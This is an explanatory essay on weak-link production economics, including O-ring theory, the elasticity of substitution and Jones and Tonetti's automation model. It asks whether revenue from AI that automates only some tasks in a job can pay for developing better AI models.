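# Weak links in production and whether partial automation pays for further AI progress

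## What has to be judged, and the concepts it takes

In partial automation, machines do some of the tasks in a job or production process and people do the rest. For example, a robot welds a car's body and workers fit the interior. How much the machine adds to output depends on the tasks left to people. If one of those tasks holds back the whole process, even a very large speed-up elsewhere may add little to output. Economists call such a task a weak link.

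The subject has drawn new attention because AI systems now do many parts of jobs but few whole jobs. AI companies pay for better models with sales revenue and money from investors who expect larger sales later. Whether AI progress can fund itself therefore depends on whether software that does part of a job earns enough to pay for developing software that does more of it.

### From one claims handler to the next AI model

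After a car accident, an insurance claims handler checks whether the policy covers it, reads police reports and medical bills, interviews claimants, negotiates, and authorises payments up to a set limit. O*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, an occupational profile from the US Department of Labor, lists 29 tasks for the job. Of those surveyed, 93% reported writing letters or memos every day. The occupation employed 356,100 people in the United States in 2024, at a median wage of $76,790.

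Some insurers have handed much of the writing to AI. Tom Wilson, chief executive of Allstate, said in January 2025 that the company's 15,000 customer service agents used AI to compose e-mails about claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025). He said Allstate had not fired people because of it but needed to hire fewer. InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says* instead reports 23,000 representatives and about 50,000 messages a day. It also quotes an Allstate executive saying that claims agents now only check the messages for accuracy. Allstate's press office tried to get publishers to remove the executive's quotes, so the exact division of labour between agents and AI is less certain than the use of AI itself.

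Fifty thousand messages a day among 23,000 people is a little over two each. Suppose a message used to take 20 minutes to write and now takes five to check (both durations are assumptions). The task is four times faster, but each person saves only about 33 minutes in an eight-hour day, or 7%. With Bloomberg Law's smaller headcount, the saving is about 10%.

If the handler's time limits how many claims get processed, those 33 minutes allow about 7% more claims a day. But many files are waiting for a police report or a repair estimate, and writing letters faster doesn't speed those up. Handling claims faster also doesn't necessarily increase the insurer's sales, because it sells policies, and the number of claims depends on accidents and storms. The insurer gains mostly through a smaller wage bill, or through better service that keeps a few more customers. At the median wage of $36.92 an hour,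 the saved time is worth about $20 a day, or $5,000 a year.

Only part of that gain goes to the AI company. If the insurer pays $600 a year per handler, the AI company receives 12% of the gain, from which it must first cover the cost of running the model. The rest, plus any money from investors, can go into research and into compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Finally, the extra spending has to produce a model that does something more for the insurer. The insurer might pay twice as much for software that could investigate a disputed accident, but would have little reason to do so for slightly better e-mails.

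The chain therefore runs from a gain in one task to finished work, then to the firm's sales or costs, the AI company's revenue, investment, and better AI, which starts the next round of this reinvestment loop. The loop can break at any link. The saved minutes may go to waste, competition among AI companies may push the $600 down to $60, or a much larger computing budget may produce nothing that customers want. Investors can cover a shortfall in revenue for some years, so a break need not stop progress at once. A number from one end of the chain can't be assumed to hold at the other, so a fourfold speed-up in drafting need not mean four times as many settled claims or four times the revenue.

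### Tasks, jobs and substitution

A task is a unit of work with its own output. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a job as a set of tasks, with pay that typically depends on how well the worker completes all of them. For the claims handler, drafting produces a letter, investigation produces a finding on who was at fault, and sign-off produces an authorised payment. Checking an AI draft is also a task, one that did not exist before software took over the drafting.

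The boundaries between tasks are partly a matter of choice. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, start from smaller units called steps. A person can do a step by hand or with AI's help, or AI can do it alone. Firms bundle steps into tasks and tasks into jobs. The difference between help and automation matters for any count of what AI "does", because a handler who asks a chatbot to polish a letter is still drafting it.

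Imas cites a 2023 study by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, which found that language models could affect half or more of the tasks of roughly 19% of US workers. The study's strictest category covers tasks that a language model could shorten by at least half. Exposure scores like these don't measure how a job's tasks depend on one another, yet people tend to misread "80% exposed" as meaning that 80% of the job will disappear.

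Tasks that depend on each other in this way are complements. More of one raises the worth of the other, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. A sound finding on fault is worth more if someone can explain it clearly to the claimant, and even the clearest letter is worth little if the finding is wrong. With substitutes, more of one lowers the worth of the other. A handler who can settle a question by telephone, for example, has less need of a letter.

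The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. It is the percentage by which a firm raises its use of one task relative to another when the relative price of the first falls by 1%. Suppose drafting becomes 10% cheaper relative to investigation. If σ is 2, the firm uses over 20% more drafting relative to investigation, and drafting takes a larger share of its spending. If σ is 0.5, the firm uses only about 5% more, and whoever sells the drafting gets a smaller share of the firm's budget even though the product has become better and cheaper.

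When σ is below 1, tasks are weak links for each other. Suppose a process has two equally important tasks, and the output of one rises tenfold. With σ at 2, total output more than quadruples, and it can keep growing as long as that task's output does. With σ at 0.5, total output rises by 82%, and it can never more than double, however much the first task's output grows.

A low σ means that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, not that machines are poor substitutes for people. Letters cannot replace investigations, but software can replace a person in writing letters and may one day replace a person in investigating. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models economic growth with low substitution between tasks and perfect substitution between machine and worker within each task. A weak link of this sort holds output back only until a rapidly improving machine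 takes it over.

### The O-ring theory

The best-known theory of production with weak links is named after the O-ring, a rubber seal. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand solid rocket motor, where hot gas had destroyed the O-rings. It found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle had contributed.

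Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, made the accident the emblem of a general kind of production, in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can sharply reduce the value of the whole product. He gave each worker a quality, q, the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 may mean a 95% chance of perfect work and a 5% chance of ruining the product. It may also mean work that always costs the product 5% of its value. With n tasks, expected output is

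y = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is capital, a is the exponent that sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone performs perfectly. The part that matters here is the product in brackets. Because the qualities multiply, small flaws compound, as a process with ten tasks shows.

| Quality of the ten tasks | Share of full value that survives |
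|---|---|
| All ten at 99% | 90% |
| All ten at 95% | 60% |
| All ten at 90% | 35% |
| Nine perfect, one at 90% | 90% |
| Nine perfect, one at 50% | 50% |

If all ten tasks start at 90% and machines then perfect nine of them, the surviving value rises from 35% to 90% and can rise no further until someone improves the tenth. Perfecting only one task raises the value from 35% to 39%, or about four percentage points, but perfecting that task when the other nine are already perfect adds ten points. Good automation of some tasks thus raises the value of doing the rest well, which is encouraging for the people who still do them. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, extends this effect to a worker who can spend the freed time on the remaining tasks.

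Losses in different tasks also multiply. In one of Kremer's examples, the quality of every worker in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, falls by half. Output then falls by 75%, and so does the return to better work in all the other tasks, which weakens the incentive to train for them. Automating a task badly could have the same effect on people doing the other tasks.

In the theory, quantity also cannot make up for poor quality. Two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, and a hundred fluent letters cannot correct a mistaken finding on fault. This limit differs from the one that comes with a low σ. In the O-ring formula, a 1% improvement in any task's quality raises output by 1%, whatever the quality of the other tasks, and output has a ceiling because quality cannot exceed 100%. When σ is below 1, the ceiling comes from having too little of some task. A claims department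 can face both limits, the first through wrong findings and the second through too few hours of investigation.

The number of tasks, n, is also a matter of judgment. Kremer notes that a waiter can be counted as doing one task with a quality of 0.97, or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the check) at about 0.99 each, and the product is the same. So "AI does nine of the ten tasks" is uninformative unless we know how the job was divided and how much damage a failure in the tenth task would do.

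The multiplication lowers output most when mistakes are independent and nobody catches them. Kremer also considered production in stages, where workers spot a defective item before wasting more work on it, and tasks with a backup, such as a second pilot. A handler who reads each AI draft before it goes out does a similar job, and where such checks are easy, the plain formula overstates the harm from an unreliable machine. Kremer's evidence was also indirect. He was trying to explain why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries and why secretaries at major law firms earn more than those at local ones, and he granted that each fact might have other causes. The theory gives a good reason to look for weak links in office work, but it cannot establish how strong their effect is in any particular job.

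### Two expectations

Many economists expect AI to bring large gains only after machines have taken over nearly everything. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive because someone must still decide what to compute. In his view, growth will speed up substantially only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds limits that more intelligence may not remove, including land, natural resources and the pace of organisational and political change.

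Applied to AI companies, this reasoning implies that automating parts of jobs will earn them little. For example, at the assumed $600 per claims handler, all the handlers in the United States would bring in about $214 million a year, while their combined wages come to around $27 billion. On this view, earning most of the money requires automating the tasks that AI cannot yet do, and an AI company may run short of funds before it can do that.

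Others expect partial automation to be enough, because revenue only has to pay for the next improvement, even if it does not transform the economy. The same $600 a year from each of 50 million office workers would come to $30 billion, without any job being fully automated. That is about 0.1% of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, so the business could grow for years with little effect on national statistics. If each improvement then automates a few more tasks, weak links may also stop limiting growth sooner than economists assume. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) takes this view of the timing and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists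 largely to how seriously economists take weak links.

The published dispute is mostly about national economic growth, and resolving it would not settle the narrower question of AI companies' finances. Weak links could hold growth near its usual 2% a year while AI revenue doubled repeatedly from a small base. The reinvestment loop depends on whether revenue keeps up with the cost of the next model. Suppose revenue starts at $30 billion and doubles with each generation of models, while the cost of a generation starts at $20 billion and triples. Revenue exceeds cost by $10 billion in the first generation, equals it at $60 billion in the second, and falls $60 billion short in the third. If costs only doubled too, the surplus would grow with each generation.

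## Estimating the most that automating some tasks can be worth

An insurer won't keep paying more for software than it gains from it, so the largest possible gain from automating some tasks limits what AI companies can earn from automating them. The usual way to find this limit is to assume a machine does the tasks instantly, perfectly and for free, then calculate how much total output would rise. The result depends on what the tasks cost before automation, how well their output can replace that of the other tasks, and what happens to the people who used to do them.

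### Deriving the ceiling

Economists mostly use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), meaning that σ stays the same whatever mix of tasks a firm uses. For two groups of tasks it is

Y = (a·X^r + b·H^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where Y is total output, X is the output of the tasks that the machine will take over, H is the output of the remaining tasks, and a and b are fixed weights. When σ is below 1, r is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is almost zero.

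Let s be the share of total costs that went to the first group before automation. In a competitive market, s equals a·(X/Y)^r, and the remaining tasks' share, 1 − s, equals b·(H/Y)^r. If X now grows without limit, the term a·X^r vanishes and output becomes b^(1/r)·H. Dividing this by the old output gives the ceiling that Jones and Tonetti use:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

This formula leaves H where it was. But the automated tasks used to take up a share s of all resources, and those resources are now free. If they move to the remaining tasks and work equally well there, H rises by the factor 1/(1 − s), and so does output. The ceiling becomes

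new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Suppose the automated tasks made up 30% of costs. The last column of the table is for a machine that is only ten times as productive as the people it replaces, instead of a free one.

| σ | Free machine, other inputs stay put | Free machine, freed resources move | Tenfold productivity, freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.37 |
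| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 1.58 |
| 0.75 | 2.92 | 4.16 | 1.76 |
| 0.9 | 24.8 | 35.4 | 1.89 |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | 2.00 |

With σ near 0, a firm needs tasks in fixed proportions, such as one letter per claim. Free letters then add nothing unless the people who wrote them move to other tasks, so the entire 43% gain comes from redeploying them. With σ at 0.5, redeployment raises the gain from 43% to 104%. Redeployment multiplies output by the same factor at every σ, 1.43 in this case, so it accounts for the largest share of the gain when σ is lowest and weak links limit output most.

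At σ = 1 there is no ceiling. Output becomes X^s × H^(1−s), so when s is 0.3, a thousandfold rise in X multiplies output about eightfold, and a millionfold rise multiplies it about 63-fold. When σ is above 1, the remaining tasks are not essential, because enough of X could replace them.

The choice of σ greatly affects the ceiling but has little effect on the gain from a tenfold improvement, which raises output by between 37% and 100% across the table. For software that makes people a few times faster, the most important number to estimate accurately is therefore the cost share s. The disagreement about σ becomes decisive only when machines are hundreds or thousands of times cheaper than people. The 1.37 in the top row follows from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

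### Applying it

The claims handler who wrote a little over two letters a day, at 20 minutes each, spent about 9% of an eight-hour day on them. If letters took no time and the handler spent the freed time on more claims, output would rise by at most 10% with σ near 0, or 21% with σ at 0.5. If the freed time went unused, the limits would be zero and 10%. The saving in that example was 7% because checking the AI's drafts takes some time.

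The share s measures cost. If software does 20 of the 29 tasks in a job description, and those 20 take up 30% of the paid hours, then s is 0.3. The share also has to come from before the automation, because a task's share of spending shrinks once the task becomes cheap, and a calculation based on the smaller share would understate how much the automation had already delivered.

The formulas can give surprisingly small gains for a whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. According to Jones and Tonetti, making all of it free and unlimited would raise GDP by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less if σ is lower. They assume cognitive work earns half of all labour income, and so a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise GDP by less than 20% with σ at 0.3 and by 50% with σ at 0.5, and would more than triple it with σ at 0.75.

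Those figures hold the other inputs fixed, so they leave half of the labour force, measured by pay, idle. If these workers could all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 80%. That is too generous, because people need time to learn new work and some of the remaining tasks depend more on machinery or land than on labour. The truth presumably lies between the two estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, has a setting for each extreme. By default, people move freely to the tasks that AI cannot do, which produces a relatively aggressive forecast. The other setting keeps them where they are, which makes the bottlenecks as strong as they can be.

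A firm that doesn't want more output can cut costs instead. With s at 0.3, the cost of each unit falls by 30% if σ is near 0 and by 51% if σ is 0.5. The firm saves this money even if it finds no new work for anyone, but the economy as a whole gains the full amount only if somebody else employs the people who leave.

A ceiling that is small relative to GDP can still be large relative to an AI company's costs. Two per cent of a $30 trillion economy is $600 billion a year, thirty times the cost of developing a $20 billion model. But $600 billion is what users would gain if the AI were free, in which case the company would earn nothing.

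When σ is below 1, the last tasks to be automated are also worth far more than the early ones. With σ at 0.5 and full redeployment, automating the first tenth of costs raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and growth, makes the same point.

### Where the idea comes from

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol noticed that some kinds of work hardly become more productive. A string quartet still takes four players about as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker makes many times more. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and a growing share of spending goes to the slowly improving sector. In the CES function, this effect, known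 as Baumol's cost disease, occurs when σ is below 1 and one group of tasks improves much faster than the other, so that overall growth approaches the rate of the slow group.

Kremer's O-ring theory brought weak links into development economics, and Charles Jones combined them with chains of suppliers in a 2011 paper. Poor electricity supply, for example, raises costs for banks and builders, which makes it harder to finance and build power stations. Aghion, Jones and Jones then applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treating AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. In their model, machines and people each have a fixed productivity at every task, and the range of tasks that machines do expands at a rate the model takes as given. The tasks left to people can hold growth down indefinitely, but growth can explode if AI does every task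 in both research and the production of goods.

### Jones and Tonetti's estimate

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the most detailed estimate of how quickly an economy might approach these ceilings. They first measure how much automation contributed to past growth, then use the result to simulate the future.

In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper than a person. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because machines improve faster than people. If a task costs the same either way today and machines improve 3.6% a year faster than people, then in twenty years a machine will do it for about half what a person would cost, leaving aside changes in wages and machine prices.

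The growth accounting starts from total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour and capital cannot explain. In the US private business sector it averaged 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti split it as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at individual tasks, plus all other gains that don't come from machines, such as better products. To separate it from the machines' contribution, the researchers needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks, which no statistical agency records. So they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. For private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so each year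 machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

Concentrating workers on fewer tasks puts more labour into each one. With σ at 0.3, this effect alone raises the effectiveness of labour by about 2.4% a year (1.7% divided by 0.7). In the data, it grew 2.3% a year, which leaves −0.1% for the baseline. The gap between machines and people must then be about 3.6% a year, because −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 is roughly 1.2. Had automation stopped in 1950 while the existing machines kept improving at the same rate, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth.

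That figure is uncertain. It rises with σ, from 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5, which implies that productivity would otherwise have fallen. It also assumes that machines tend to take over tasks with above-average labour costs first. It depends most on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half as fast, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6% a year to 0.1%, and the main finding would no longer hold. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key "weak link" in their results.

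In the simulation, part of output also pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines much better and people slightly better. Machines then become the cheaper choice for more tasks, which raises output and provides more money for research. In the baseline, machines improve at the pace measured for private business. In the fast scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved about 9.5% a year faster than people.

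Jones and Tonetti issued the paper as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026. Its earlier drafts and slides carried warnings that the numbers might change, and they did:

| Version | Baseline σ | Income above trend in 2040, baseline | Income above trend in 2060, baseline | Growth rate in 2040, fast scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 4% | 19% | – |
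| March 2026 | 0.3 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 | 0.2 | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The May value of σ is the one Bayesian Investor quotes from the paper, and the May growth figures come from Jones's slides. The baseline hardly changes between versions because each has to match the same past. An economy 4% richer than its trend in 2040 would be hard to distinguish from one without AI. In the May version of the fast scenario, income per person in 2040 is 3.2 times its trend level.

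Changes to the model matter more for the distant future. In Jones and Tonetti's January slides, baseline growth explodes, and income becomes infinite after about 178 years. In the March version, growth rises very slowly and levels off at 19% a year. Whether the simulation explodes depends on how strongly extra output feeds back into growth through research, and a lower σ weakens that feedback.

They also vary whether machines can eventually do the last tasks. If machines can never do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity at the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 when σ is 0.3, and growth then falls back to the rate at which people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. The baseline paths for these cases are nearly identical for the next 75 years, so whether some work will always need people matters little for AI companies' income in the 2030s.

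### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey raises several objections to the model. In the model, ideas improve all tasks at once, whereas real companies aim research at whatever is holding them back. It does not separately represent AI that improves AI. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as investment allows. It has either a person or a machine do each task, although people often use AI to do a task better. The numbers describing how research produces ideas come from decades when researchers did not have AI.

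Some of these points are easy to answer. Firms have always had reason to automate their most expensive tasks, so the historical pace already includes directed research, though not as much as AI might make possible. A digital worker who does a task alone counts as a machine in Jones and Tonetti's terms, so having many of them would show up as faster automation. The point about joint work is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at individual tasks by 0.5% a year, a number they chose by introspection. If AI made people improve at the remaining tasks by 2% a year, the weak links would strengthen four times as fast. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

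The blog Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over the slow tasks soon, and the value of σ would then matter little compared with the speed of automation. It expects robots with general human ability around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti list work such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building as likely to need people for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It also objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of general-purpose AI.

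At the post-war average of 1.7% a year, the share of tasks left to people halves in about 41 years, and at the computer industry's 4.2% it halves in under 17. To get from the 19% that people still did in 2023 to 1% by 2040, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the post-war average. Bayesian Investor's main evidence that this is possible is the rapid rise in the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Its tasks are largely software tasks, though, and the blog's extension of the trend to wiring and nursing is a prediction about robots, which the measurements do not cover.

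Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, take a position between the two camps. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but think that economic growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely. Such growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy, people to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, and firms to find buyers and invest. AI would also have to automate research without setting off cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas call 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline, which would double income in about 15 years. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

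The baseline's 4% by 2040 is best read as the outcome if AI automates work no faster than earlier machines did. That assumption is cautious, given how quickly AI's abilities are growing. The fast scenario seems a better starting point for anyone who expects that pace to hold outside software, and the case for going beyond the fast scenario depends on robots.

### Evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti take their evidence on σ from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which is slightly different. A review of many such studies by Gechert and colleagues (2022) found an average elasticity of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing, using data on individual plants, and Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5 across US industries. When wages rise, a firm can use less of the tasks that people do or give some of those tasks to machines. The measured elasticity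 includes both responses, while σ covers only the change in the mix of tasks. σ should therefore be lower than these estimates, which is why Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 in March.

Two other facts fit a σ below 1. Computers' share of national income has fallen since 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. The measured effectiveness of capital in private business also fell by about 1% a year from 1950, as one would expect if automation kept spreading a given stock of machines over more tasks. Neither fact gives a precise value for σ. National statistics on AI can't yet help either, since Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far and that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

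These estimates describe sectors and whole economies, where σ is likely to be higher than inside a firm. Even if one insurer can't replace investigation with anything else, its customers may move to another insurer that needs less of it, and the sector as a whole would then have substituted away from investigation. An economy-wide estimate of 0.3 is therefore a poor guide to σ between the tasks of a single job, which none of these studies estimates.

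A manager can estimate σ roughly by direct observation. Suppose a claims department sends two letters per investigated claim, and AI then cuts the full cost of a letter, including checking, to a quarter. If σ is near 0, the department still sends two letters per claim. If σ is 0.3 it sends about three, and if σ is 0.5 it sends four. The comparison works only if the quality of the letters stays similar and nothing else has changed the cost of investigating. The department also needs time to adjust. A month after the software arrives, company rules may still fix the number of letters, so a count then would wrongly suggest that the tasks are perfect complements.

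## Checking whether a job's tasks can be separated

The ceiling formulas assume that a machine can take over one task in a job without changing how well people do the rest. For the claims handler, this assumption matters as much as the software's speed. AI drafting saved about 33 minutes a day, and the handler's other tasks took about 437 minutes. The saving would disappear if those tasks took 7.5% longer, perhaps because the handler used to get to know the file by writing to the claimant, and it would double if fewer interruptions cut their time by 7.5%.

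Employers keep several tasks in one job when separating them costs more than it saves. Economists call this task bundling. Automating part of such a job can make the remaining work easier or harder, though economists have more theory than evidence on both effects.

### How freed time improves the tasks that are left

Gans and Goldfarb apply O-ring production to a single worker's day. The worker has h hours and divides them among n tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it times the worker's productivity, a, and the qualities multiply to give output. For any task, the firm can rent a machine that delivers a fixed quality, θ (theta), at a cost of r. The worker then spends the freed hours on the other tasks. If machines do k of the n tasks, output is

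θ^k × (a·h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a job has four tasks and a worker has four hours. The worker's quality at a task equals the hours spent on it (a = 1), and machines have a quality of 1 and cost 1.4 per task.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output | Output minus machine costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | −0.2 |

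Output more than doubles when the firm automates one task, even though the machine does it no better than the worker did. The gain comes entirely from the extra 20 minutes the worker can spend on each of the other three tasks. A worse machine would also raise output, as long as its quality was above 0.42.

If each machine costs 1.4, a manager who assessed them separately would reject all four, because one machine alone adds only 1.37. But two machines together add 3 and cost 2.8. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm that assesses tasks one at a time can reach the wrong answer.

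A firm may also adopt several machines at once. If the rental cost falls gradually from 2, the firm in the example rents nothing until the cost drops below 1.5, and then it rents two machines. Renting just one is not the best choice at any price. Improvements in quality have a similar effect. With the cost fixed at 1.4, the firm rents nothing if the machines' quality is 0.97 and two if it is 0.98. An AI company could therefore improve its product steadily for a long time before it earned anything from such a customer.

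Partial automation can raise labour income too. With two machines, output minus machine costs is 1.2 instead of 1, so the firm could pay the worker up to 20% more. Whether the firm does so depends partly on how easily it could hire someone else. Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative.

The third machine adds nothing, because a worker with two hours for each of the two remaining tasks already does them twice as well as a machine would. This firm would pay at most 1.37 for one machine, 3 for two, and 3 for three. A company whose AI can do three of the four tasks therefore earns no more from this firm than a company whose AI can do two.

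These results depend on how much extra time improves a task. The model assumes that twice the time gives twice the quality, without limit, whereas in Kremer's theory quality cannot exceed 100%. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output would be 1, 1.54, 2 and 2 with zero, one, two and three machines. The firm would then rent one machine when the cost fell below 0.54 and another when it fell below 0.46, so adoption would no longer be sudden and AI would be worth much less to the firm. An extra hour spent on a disputed claim may turn up a missing witness, but an extra hour spent authorising a payment adds little.

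The worker must also be able to move time between tasks. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) calls this worker flexibility and points out that most models assume it is perfect. A claims handler waiting for a police report can't use the saved half-hour to investigate that claim, though another file may be ready.

### A test at the supermarket checkout

Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, tested part of this idea in a field experiment in Singapore, using payment machines instead of AI. They studied four outlets of a supermarket group that had both conventional and scan-only counters. At a conventional counter, the cashier scans the shopping and collects payment. At a scan-only counter, the cashier scans and packs, and the customer pays at a machine. Cashiers rotated between the two by arrangement with the store managers, so the researchers could compare the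 same cashier's work at each. They also controlled for the day and hour.

Cashiers who no longer collect payment will serve more customers even if they scan no faster, so Gong and Png measured scanning speed. Cashiers scanned items more than 10% faster at scan-only counters, and the slower cashiers gained more. Suppose scanning takes two minutes per customer and payment takes one. Without payment, a cashier can serve 30 customers an hour instead of 20, and scanning 10% faster raises that to 33. A calculation that treated the tasks as separable would predict only 30.

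The mechanism differs a little from Gans and Goldfarb's. At conventional counters, cashiers who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to collect payment, which suggests that effort on one task makes the other harder. Handling cash is stressful, and switching between tasks takes mental effort. Cashiers who no longer had to do either scanned faster, whereas a worker in the O-ring model would spend more time on each item.

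Gong and Png found no strong evidence that the result came from practice or from different customers choosing different counters. They could not fully rule out customer differences, because even the same customer may behave differently at a scan-only counter. They also had no counters where one person scanned and another took the money, so they could not separate the effect of the machine from that of specialisation in general.

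Payment is also an unusually easy task to remove because it comes at the end, takes a known form, and leaves the cashier nothing to check. With most office work that AI now does, someone has to read a draft, which is a new interruption. The experiment is good evidence that people can get better at their remaining tasks, but I would not assume the 10% applies to a claims department.

### When doing one task helps with another

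At the checkout, effort on one task made the other harder, but in other jobs, doing one task makes a person better at another. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives an example from the economist Philip Trammell, in which a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. People may find it easier to debug code they wrote themselves, which would explain why "coder" and "debugger" are not separate jobs.

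Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it. If AI writes the code, but debugging the AI's code takes seven hours, the programmer saves only one hour, even though AI does half of the original job. If debugging took nine hours, the programmer would do better to keep writing the code by hand. Once AI can also debug, the programmer saves all eight hours.

Trammell's paper *Workflows and Automation* analyzes clusters of related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster has little or no effect on output, because workers still do some of those tasks by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more, because the firm can then use the machines fully. The gain is even larger if machines learn from one task to the next and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person.

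AI companies may therefore earn little from early products, even ones that work well, and much more from later ones. This argument is theoretical, and the size of the learning effect surely varies. For example, a claims handler may learn a lot about a case from writing to the claimant but nothing from sending a standard reminder.

### Why AI takes over neighbouring steps together

The order of the work matters too. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps to produce each unit of output, so σ between steps is zero. In an augmented step, a worker prompts the AI, checks the result, and tries again if it is wrong. In an automated step, the AI passes its result to the next AI step without anyone checking it.

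A data scientist might define a question, fetch data, analyse it, draft a report and present the findings. AI could do the three middle steps in one go, and the data scientist would check only the report. Fetching and analysis are then automated, and drafting is augmented. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps an AI chain.

A chain saves checking but fails more often, because every step in it has to succeed. The expected time that the worker spends on it is

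time to check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

where each q is the AI's chance of success at one step and m is the number of steps in the chain. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three consecutive steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, step done alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow by hand, reliable with AI | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
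| Hard for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Easy for AI | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Done separately, the first two steps take less work by hand and the last takes less with AI, for a total of 35.4 units. Chaining all three with AI takes 15.6. The chain succeeds about once in four attempts, so the worker checks nearly four results on average, but each check takes only 4 units and the chain replaces 31 units of manual work. The firm gives the middle step to AI even though the AI usually fails at it, because keeping a person there would break the chain.

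The result relies on the final check being quick and reliable. In the model, checking the end of the chain takes no longer than checking the last step alone, and the worker notices every failure. The first assumption can be relaxed somewhat, since the chain would still beat 35.4 if the check took up to nine units instead of four. The second is more worrying in practice. If AI investigates a car accident and writes the letter, a handler who reads only the letter may approve a well-written account of the wrong finding.

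Whether chains form depends on how the steps are arranged. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's research, slides and examples are all part of preparation, so AI can do them together. A tutor does the same kinds of work between questions to the student, so few of those steps can be chained.

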